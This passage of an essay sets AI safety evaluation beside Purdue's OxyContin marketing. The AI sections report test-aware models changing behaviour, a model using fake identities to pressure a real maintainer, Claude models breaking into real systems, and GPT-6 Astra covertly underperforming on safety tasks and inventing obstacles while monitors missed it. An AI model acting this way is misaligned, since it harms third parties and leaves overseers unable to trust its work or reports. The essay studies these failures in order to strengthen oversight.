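### What a clean result rules out

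Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent test conversations and the model gives dangerous advice in none of them. A model that gives such advice in a fraction *p* of conversations has a (1 − *p*)^1,000 chance of producing this result. If *p* is 0.3 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent.

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the one at which a clean result would have a one-in-twenty chance. By the "rule of three", that rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

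In a billion similar conversations, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3 million failures. That is the upper limit, and on the test's evidence the true number could be anywhere from zero to 3 million. A billion is a realistic number of conversations, since OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and even that would allow up to 1,000 failures in a billion conversations.

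The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If the developer tested only single questions, even a million trials without a failure would not show how the model behaves at the two-hundredth message of a conversation, just as data on more hospital patients would not have shown Porter and Jick what happened at home. An accurate claim might be "In 1,000 single-message tests in English, an early version of the model gave no dangerous advice." Without the conditions, this becomes "the model gave no dangerous advice in testing", and a customer may take it to mean that the model is safe.

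People can overgeneralise from bad results in the same way. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (about 21 per cent) the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case it created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The 21 per cent rate does not apply to ordinary Claude sessions, because the task was hacking, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

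### Where tests differ from ordinary use

Many evaluations last for one question or a short exchange, while some people talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) measured a related effect on ordinary tasks such as writing code. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models received the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average when the instructions were spread out. The study measured ability, not safety, but it shows that a single-message score can be a poor predictor of performance later in a conversation.

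A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for random guessing.

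There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on training models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent after the training. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was being tested, and when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more or less aware of this, the rate of covert actions changed. The training may well have improved the model, but it is unclear how much of the fall would persist outside the laboratory.

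Anthropic's August risk report lists models' awareness of evaluations among its limitations, saying it "may be more prevalent than we believe". More realistic tests help for a while, but newer models may be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use.

A developer's description of its own test conditions can also be false without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. An evaluation partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the open internet. The cases are more ambiguous as evidence about the model's intentions, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks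 it would avoid elsewhere.

### METR's review of Anthropic's "low" risk of misalignment

Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment on more than a single test. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

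The August argument consists of eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. Others are that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if misalignment did occur. Some of the supporting arguments are weaker than the conclusion they support. For example, Anthropic's experience with deliberately flawed training is evidence only that unknown severe misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

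Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't fail together. Suppose three arguments each have a 1 in 5 chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 125. If they share a weakness, such as relying on tests that the model can recognise, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. Readers can therefore learn little from a long chain of claims until someone has checked how far the claims depend on each other.

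METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July 2026 was low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

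METR read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons to withhold them, since a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

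Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal risk report, so METR did not examine the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to its conclusions.

Saying that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low would be accurate but misleading. That conclusion may hold for the next model if the risk is low because safeguards work, but it will stop holding as models improve if the risk is low because the model lacks the ability to do great harm. METR's next assessment was about how quickly that was happening.

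### The evidence METR saw and the public did not

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

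The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A reader with only the published numbers could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was large or small.

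METR thought a large one more likely because of other evidence, but it writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety reason and an obvious commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

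METR could disclose that the redactions existed and that its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the subjects it could not discuss. This is much better than omitting the material silently, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally check its evidence. Even Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, had not seen the full version. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all.

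The assessment also let the public compare an earlier claim with what Anthropic knew at the time. In its public risk report in August, the company had described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in the internal version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

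Anthropic's own threshold was two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

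The August sentence accurately reported Anthropic's best guess but left out the company's doubt on a point where that doubt mattered. This omission came to light in less than three months, through an evaluator Anthropic had given access, while Purdue's came to light after years of litigation.

### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

Anthropic's terms for METR varied a good deal over the autumn of 2026.

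| Work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR on AI research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

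METR took no payment for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation or the November assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units used to meter model use, and METR spent most of them on data analysis. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens. Access matters more to an evaluator than money, because it can't evaluate a model without access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

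The November assessment shows two other ways a company can affect an evaluation without changing its text. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A member of the METR team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny.

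In October Anthropic gave METR broader access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

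Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic nevertheless pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement and said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture would have reason to want a good result even if someone else paid for the evaluation, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its own clients.

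Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic even without payment. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

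METR's published work is evidence against part of Gyges's argument. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic agreed to revise the public document, and METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review. Evaluators who publish such criticism are not obviously captured, even if they are friends of the developer. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. The FDA could have refused to approve OxyContin, whereas METR can only publish its assessment of a model, and only while the company gives it access.

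Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment in AI agents that the companies used internally. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Anthropic appears often in this evidence partly because it has allowed so much outside inspection, and a company that allowed no outside inspection would have fewer documented failings.

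### Industry money in AI research and benchmarks

Companies also pay for much of the wider research that outsiders might rely on. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. About 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. The people best able to test a frontier model therefore often work for a company that makes one, or need such a company's permission or computing credits, although this does not prove bias.

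Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think governments should treat missing evidence differently when companies control much of it. Most people agree that policy should follow evidence, but in that situation a government that waits for proof of harm may wait a long time. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. The three researchers propose that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, by making companies document and share more of what they know.

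One weakness of the historical comparison is that Casper and colleagues could choose industries already known to have hidden serious harm. Demands for better evidence have also stopped governments from acting on false alarms. But the proposal does not depend on AI resembling tobacco, because if the risks are small, better evidence would help to show it.

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of undisclosed company money behind an AI benchmark, though it tests mathematical ability rather than safety. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished problems, on which the best models scored under 2 per cent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions.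 Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch had agreed not to disclose the partnership earlier, and later called its lack of transparency a mistake. It also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on the problems, and it was preparing a set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders could not properly judge the 25 per cent score when OpenAI announced it, because they did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of the solutions.

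When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 per cent. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems, and the public model was not the version OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores could therefore be accurate, but a customer who relied on the 25 per cent from December would have expected too much of the model on sale.

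### Damaging results that developers published themselves

The comparison with Purdue is weakest in the reporting of safety findings. Purdue did not publish the two trial reports that mentioned misuse, whereas AI developers regularly publish findings that make their products look bad.

OpenAI reported a safety problem in one of its own models on 4 November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra, then one of its best models, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10 per cent in the safety version, without saying that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

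The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. Its own monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which had increased during training for reasons OpenAI could not determine. These disclosures are hard to read as advertising. They also bear on how far developers can rely on AI to check AI, as they increasingly do. Anthropic's August risk report, for instance, includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

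That report also contained unflattering disclosures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters for eleven months on 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it assessed the risk in February, and it revised that assessment to a less reassuring one. The company also disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had left some agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. In his post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing things it did not have to, assuming it had not left out something worse.

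Readers can't check that assumption, and some companies have been less open. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available, and Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a system card. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, but it leaves the choice of tests largely to them.

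A company can also be more candid in a technical document than with lawmakers. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked this back and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's technical assessment of the same incidents was much more detailed, but members of Congress are more likely to read a letter.

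Candour is also limited because a company can only disclose what it has found. Anthropic's February verdict on biological risk was wrong for a reason the company did not know. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August because it was gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation, and found a fourth break-in there, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company published all of this voluntarily.

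## How OxyContin was marketed and how much harm that caused

Purdue's sales force took the company's assurances about addiction to tens of thousands of doctors. GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003) reconstructs that campaign. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, investigates for Congress. Its staff interviewed Purdue's managers and sales representatives, as well as some of the doctors who prescribed the most OxyContin. They also read the company's marketing plans and training materials. GAO could not measure how much harm the campaign had done. Economists have since tried to, by comparing places more exposed to the drug's launch with places less exposed.

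### Which doctors the sales force visited

Purdue had 318 sales positions for OxyContin in 1996 and 671 in 2000. Another drug company, Abbott Laboratories, supplied at least 300 more representatives each year under a joint promotion agreement. Each Purdue representative kept a list of about 105 to 140 doctors and usually visited each one every three or four weeks. Together, these lists covered at most about 44,500 doctors in 1996 and between 70,500 and 94,000 in 2000.

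Purdue used prescribing data from the market research firm IMS Health to choose these doctors. It gave its representatives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports showing which doctors had prescribed OxyContin or other opioids and how often. Representatives had to concentrate on doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, including those who used MS Contin, Purdue's older morphine tablet. The company also wanted to find family doctors and other primary care doctors who would widen the market. By 2003, primary care doctors made up nearly half of OxyContin's prescribers, and the DEA worried that Purdue was promoting the drug to doctors without enough training in pain management.

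Targeting doctors who wrote many opioid prescriptions made commercial sense because they could add more sales than doctors who wrote few. But a careful cancer specialist and a careless prescriber could look much the same in a report that only counted prescriptions, and both would get regular visits from sales representatives.

### Bonuses, conferences and free prescriptions

Purdue estimated that the bonuses it paid for OxyContin sales rose from about $1 million in 1996 to about $40 million in 2001. That year the average representative had a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500, and the highest bonus was nearly $240,000. Purdue raised the sales quotas as OxyContin sales grew, so representatives had to sell more to earn the same basic bonus. After a federal prosecutor pointed out in 2001 that one doctor's prescriptions could determine a representative's bonus, Purdue limited how much a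 representative could earn from growth in a single doctor's prescribing.

Purdue also used doctors to persuade other doctors. In OxyContin's first five years, the company held more than 40 conferences on pain management and public speaking, usually at resorts in places such as Boca Raton, Florida. It paid the travel, hotel and meal costs of more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses. By mid-2002 nearly 2,500 doctors had been on its list of speakers, and over 1,000 of them were active. Purdue told GAO that less than 1 per cent of the doctors its representatives called on attended these conferences in any year, but the conferences also influenced doctors who did not attend, because the speakers went on to address colleagues at hospitals and local medical meetings, for a fee. Purdue also paid for or sponsored over 20,000 educational programmes about pain between 1996 and July 2002.

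From 1998, representatives gave doctors coupons that patients could exchange for a free first prescription. For the first two years, each coupon covered a 30-day supply, long enough for physical dependence to develop. Patients had redeemed about 34,000 coupons by the time Purdue ended the scheme in 2001. GAO does not report how many of those patients kept taking the drug.

Some of this was ordinary practice. The makers of two similar opioids, Avinza and Kadian, also offered coupons, and Avinza's maker had its own list of paid speakers. Purdue differed mainly in how much it spent. According to a DEA analysis, promoting OxyContin in its first six years on the market cost 6 to 12 times as much as promoting MS Contin or Duragesic, a competing fentanyl patch, in theirs.

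### How Purdue played down dependence

Until 2001, Purdue's representatives told doctors that OxyContin was the drug "to start with and to stay with". The slogan encouraged doctors to choose it as a patient's first opioid, ahead of shorter-acting tablets, and to continue it long term, although Purdue's trials lasted only a few weeks and provided no evidence for long treatment. Purdue also contrasted "the hard way" of taking other opioids with the "easy way" of taking OxyContin twice a day.

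From 1998, Purdue also distributed 15,000 copies of a video, *I Got My Life Back*, to doctors. In it, a doctor stated that opioids cause addiction in less than 1 per cent of patients. In 1999, the company gave its representatives 14,000 copies of a second video with the same figure, partly for use in waiting rooms to ease patients' worries about taking opioids. The figure comes from the 1980 letter about hospital patients, and the FDA told GAO that nobody had substantiated it.

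The FDA had approved some of Purdue's reassurances. OxyContin's original label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of a drug, and it described addiction as rare when doctors used opioids legitimately. GAO noted that Purdue based its claims of low abuse liability on the label. But the label did not contain the 1 per cent figure, and it stated that OxyContin's potential for abuse was similar to morphine's.

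Purdue also benefited from many doctors' mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine, when it is nearly twice as strong, and the company chose not to correct them. *Republican Support and Economic Hardship* (Arteaga and Barone, 2025), a study of the epidemic's economic and political effects, quotes a company executive who knew about the mistake and said, "I do not plan to do anything about that."

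### From cancer pain to other pain

Purdue already sold MS Contin for cancer pain, but the drug's patent was due to expire in 1996, and one purpose of OxyContin was to keep those patients from switching to cheap generics. The market for other pain was much larger, and Purdue planned to reach it through cancer specialists. Under the September 1995 launch plan, which Arteaga and Barone found in court records, these specialists would start patients on OxyContin and send them back to their family doctors, who would become comfortable with the drug and then prescribe it for other kinds of chronic pain.

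GAO found that Purdue promoted OxyContin from the outset for pain from arthritis and injuries as well as cancer. Between 1997 and 2002, OxyContin prescriptions for cancer pain rose from about 250,000 to just over 1 million, while those for other pain rose from about 670,000 to 6.2 million, increasing their share of the total from 73 to 85 per cent. Annual sales rose from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002.

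This growth doesn't show how much the marketing achieved, because doctors were also shifting their use of other opioids towards non-cancer pain. Between 1997 and 2002, the share of prescriptions written for such pain rose from 46 to 72 per cent for Duragesic and from 42 to 65 per cent for morphine products. Medical societies, partly with opioid companies' money, were urging doctors to treat pain more seriously, and GAO thought that "fortuitous timing" might have helped OxyContin.

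### Sales data that could have revealed abuse

Newspapers began reporting abuse of OxyContin in 2000. In autumn 2002 Purdue told its sales representatives to look for 11 signs of abuse, such as a sudden unexplained change in a doctor's prescribing or a large number of patients who paid cash, and to report them to the company's lawyers. By September 2003 Purdue had referred 39 doctors and other health workers to the authorities, mostly because of reports from its sales representatives.

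Purdue used prescribing data to find customers from 1996, but took more than six years to start using it to look for abuse. Its representatives could evidently recognise suspicious prescribing when asked, but they had a financial reason not to report it, since the doctor might be one of their best customers. A chatbot company with detailed records of who uses its product most has a similar choice between using those records for growth and using them to look for harm.

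Prescribing data would not have made the problem easy to find. In 2001 Purdue tried to predict which counties would become "hot spots" of abuse, but it gave up the next year after concluding that nearly two-thirds of the counties it had picked had no problem. That implies more than a third did, which seems high enough to justify checking the rest.

### Five states where Purdue expected few sales

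GAO could not determine whether abuse was worse where OxyContin sold best, because the government's data on drug abuse came late, rarely identified brands and left out rural areas, where the first reports had come from. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) instead used death certificates to compare the five states that had triplicate programmes in 1996 with the other states.

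Purdue had learned from focus groups before the launch that doctors in triplicate states did not want to prescribe OxyContin. They disliked the paperwork and feared that the state would use the forms to question their medical judgement. Many could not have prescribed it at all, since even in 2001 only 57.6 per cent of California's doctors had requested the forms. The focus group report recommended promoting OxyContin only to doctors in other states, because the few prescriptions expected in triplicate states would probably not justify separate marketing. Purdue also seems to have tried to change the rules, as its 1999 budget included $750,000 for a programme to influence the regulation of opioid prescribing in those states.

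In 2000, the other states received more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues then used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate what this did to overdose deaths:

effect = (change in the other states' death rate) − (change in the triplicate states' death rate)

Measuring the change in deaths within each group removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two, such as a long history of drug use in one. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a national campaign to treat pain. The remaining difference is the effect of OxyContin's launch, provided that deaths would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

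Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, but we can check the comparison using the years before the 1996 launch. Overdose death rates were higher in the triplicate states than in the other states then, and the two groups followed similar trends. After the launch, deaths grew rapidly in the other states and much more slowly in the triplicate states. Within a few years the triplicate states had the lower death rate, and the gap was still widening in 2017.

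| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year in the other states | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Over the 22 years, the other states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have had 4.21 fewer, a reduction of 34 per cent, if they had been triplicate states at the launch. In a state of 10 million people, that is about 420 fewer deaths a year. For deaths involving opioids, the estimated reduction is 3.16 out of 6.98, or 45 per cent. The percentages in the table are larger mainly because they compare the extra deaths with the lower rate estimated without them.

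### Could something else about the five states explain the gap?

Four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country, and large or urban states might have had fewer new overdose deaths for reasons unrelated to OxyContin. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared them with the four largest of the other states, Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, and the gap got bigger. The gap also remained when they compared only urban counties, or only states with some kind of prescription monitoring in 1996. They did not find a similar change in cocaine deaths.

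With only five triplicate states, chance is a serious concern. To test for this, the economists reran the analysis on groups of five other states as if they had triplicate programmes. No group had growth in deaths as low as the real triplicate states did in all three periods.

They also looked at hydrocodone, a common opioid that was mostly in a less strictly controlled class, so doctors did not need triplicate forms for it. The two groups of states received almost the same amount of it per person throughout. If patients or doctors in the triplicate states had simply been less interested in opioids, those states should have received less hydrocodone too.

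Idaho fits the pattern less well. It took up OxyContin faster than the other four states, perhaps because it was already replacing its triplicate forms, yet its overdose deaths still grew slowly. Alpert and colleagues suggest that more of the demand there may have been for legitimate treatment.

In the years after the launch, the five triplicate states had working forms and probably fewer sales visits, so it is hard to fully separate the effects of the two. Indiana and Michigan had triplicate programmes until 1994, and if such programmes left doctors with lasting habits of caution, deaths there should have grown slowly too. Instead they grew almost as fast as in states that had never had the forms. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause, but the evidence from Indiana and Michigan shows only that old forms gave no lasting protection, and forms still in use may have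 had an effect.

Part of the evidence that marketing explains the difference comes from later years. All five states had ended their triplicate programmes by 2004, but deaths there continued to grow more slowly than in other states. Purdue kept sending its representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most, and most of them were in the other states. Alpert and colleagues have no figures for what Purdue spent in each state at the launch, but its promotional payments to doctors for OxyContin in 2013–2016 were 44 to 71 per cent higher per resident in the other states, which fits this account.

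The study was possible only because five states had a rule that the rest lacked. If a chatbot reaches every state on the same day under the same rules, researchers cannot make this kind of comparison.

### What critics of the triplicate study dispute

Alpert and colleagues also roughly estimated that OxyContin's introduction accounted for 79 per cent of the rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. This estimate is much less secure than the 34 per cent figure because OxyContin was sold even in the triplicate states. With no data from a state without the drug, the economists had to extrapolate well beyond the difference they had observed.

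In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined* (2023), the economist Robert Kaestner rejects this figure and argues that conceptual and empirical problems make the study's evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug and its marketing account for some of the increase in opioid deaths, but only as part of a broad rise in all prescription opioids from 1991 to 2012. The journal gave Alpert and colleagues very little time to answer him in the same issue and invited them to reply later.

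The triplicate forms covered every Schedule II opioid, which supports Kaestner's view. The five states may therefore have escaped a wider increase in strong painkillers, of which OxyContin was only a part. Prescriptions for other oxycodone products did rise more in the states without triplicate programmes.

Alpert and colleagues explain this as a side effect of Purdue's campaign, which promoted strong opioids in general. They have some evidence for this. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, prescription rates for other oxycodone products differed between the two groups of states only after 1996. In surveys from 2004 to 2013, people in states without triplicate programmes also reported much more misuse of OxyContin but about the same misuse of other painkillers, so it is unlikely that OxyContin mattered no more than the others. Still, the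 34 per cent is best understood as the effect of everything that followed from a more open market in 1996, including deaths from other companies' tablets and, later, illegal drugs, as well as from OxyContin itself.

### A second comparison, using cancer deaths

Arteaga and Barone based their study on Purdue's plan to enter the market through cancer patients. If Purdue followed the plan, places with more cancer in 1996 should have received more of the early marketing, and people there with other kinds of pain would have seen the same doctors as the cancer patients. They divided the country into 625 local areas and used each area's 1996 cancer death rate as a stand-in for its exposure to the launch. They compared areas within the same state, so differences between state laws, including triplicate programmes, cannot explain their results.

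They report the effect of one standard deviation more cancer mortality, which is roughly the typical distance between an area and the average. By 2012 this difference had led to 0.97 more opioid doses per person, 65 per cent of the starting average, and had raised deaths from prescription opioids by 61 per cent of their average before the epidemic. By 2017 it had raised deaths from all drugs by 46 per cent. The extra deaths were mainly among young and middle-aged adults, with no significant effect on people aged 55 and over, so it is unlikely that most of those who died were cancer patients.

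Places with a lot of cancer are also older and less healthy in other ways, which could bias the comparison. However, before 1996 drug deaths had followed the same trend in areas with high and low cancer rates. Arteaga and Barone also repeated the analysis with cancer deaths from 1976, and these did not predict opioid deaths in 1982–1994. Their results changed little when they allowed for each area's age profile, competition from Chinese imports, recessions and the spread of industrial robots.

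Researchers disagree about how much Purdue's effort to move MS Contin prescribers to OxyContin affected where the crisis was worst. Powell, who also worked on the triplicate study, sees little evidence that it caused notable geographic differences. Arteaga and Barone find that areas with more MS Contin prescriptions in 1994 had more early OxyContin prescriptions, and their study depends on that link more than the triplicate study does. But the two studies rely on different features of the launch and have different weaknesses, and both find that places with more exposure to OxyContin went on to have many more deaths.

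Payments to doctors provide weaker evidence. *Addressing the Opioid Crisis through an Interdisciplinary Task Force in Cincinnati, Ohio* summarises a study of $39.7 million in opioid marketing to 67,507 doctors in 2,208 counties from 2013 to 2015, or about $590 per doctor. The study linked this marketing to more prescribing and, later, to more overdose deaths. Like other research on such payments, it is limited because companies may have spent more where demand was already high, and because the crisis was moving to illegal drugs by 2013.

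### Was economic despair the real cause?

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have argued that worsening economic and social conditions led to more "deaths of despair" from suicide, alcohol and drugs. On this view, people would have turned to some drug even without OxyContin. The theory fits the fact that overdose deaths rose fastest among people who had not been to college.

Currie and Schwandt (2023), in *The Opioid Epidemic Was Not Caused by Economic Distress*, find little relationship between the crisis and job opportunities at the time. Places and generations that had been through a poor labour market later had more opioid deaths, but the effect was modest compared with the size of the epidemic. According to Powell, Currie and Schwandt also note that the crisis affected Black Americans less than white Americans until recently, even though Black Americans had long had worse economic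 prospects.

If despair explained the gap in overdose deaths between the two groups of states in the triplicate study, suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease should have followed the same pattern after OxyContin's launch, but neither did. The gap in suicides was already growing before 1996 and continued to grow, so the two groups differed in other ways too. Adjusting for unemployment did not change the results.

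Economic hardship may still have made the drug's effects worse. Powell finds that greater exposure to OxyContin raised deaths most among people without a college education. The epidemic can also cause hardship. Arteaga and Barone estimate that by 2012, one standard deviation more exposure had raised applications for federal disability insurance by 12 per cent. When a poor county has many overdoses today, it is therefore unclear whether the poverty or the overdoses came first.

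### How much of the blame belongs to heroin and fentanyl?

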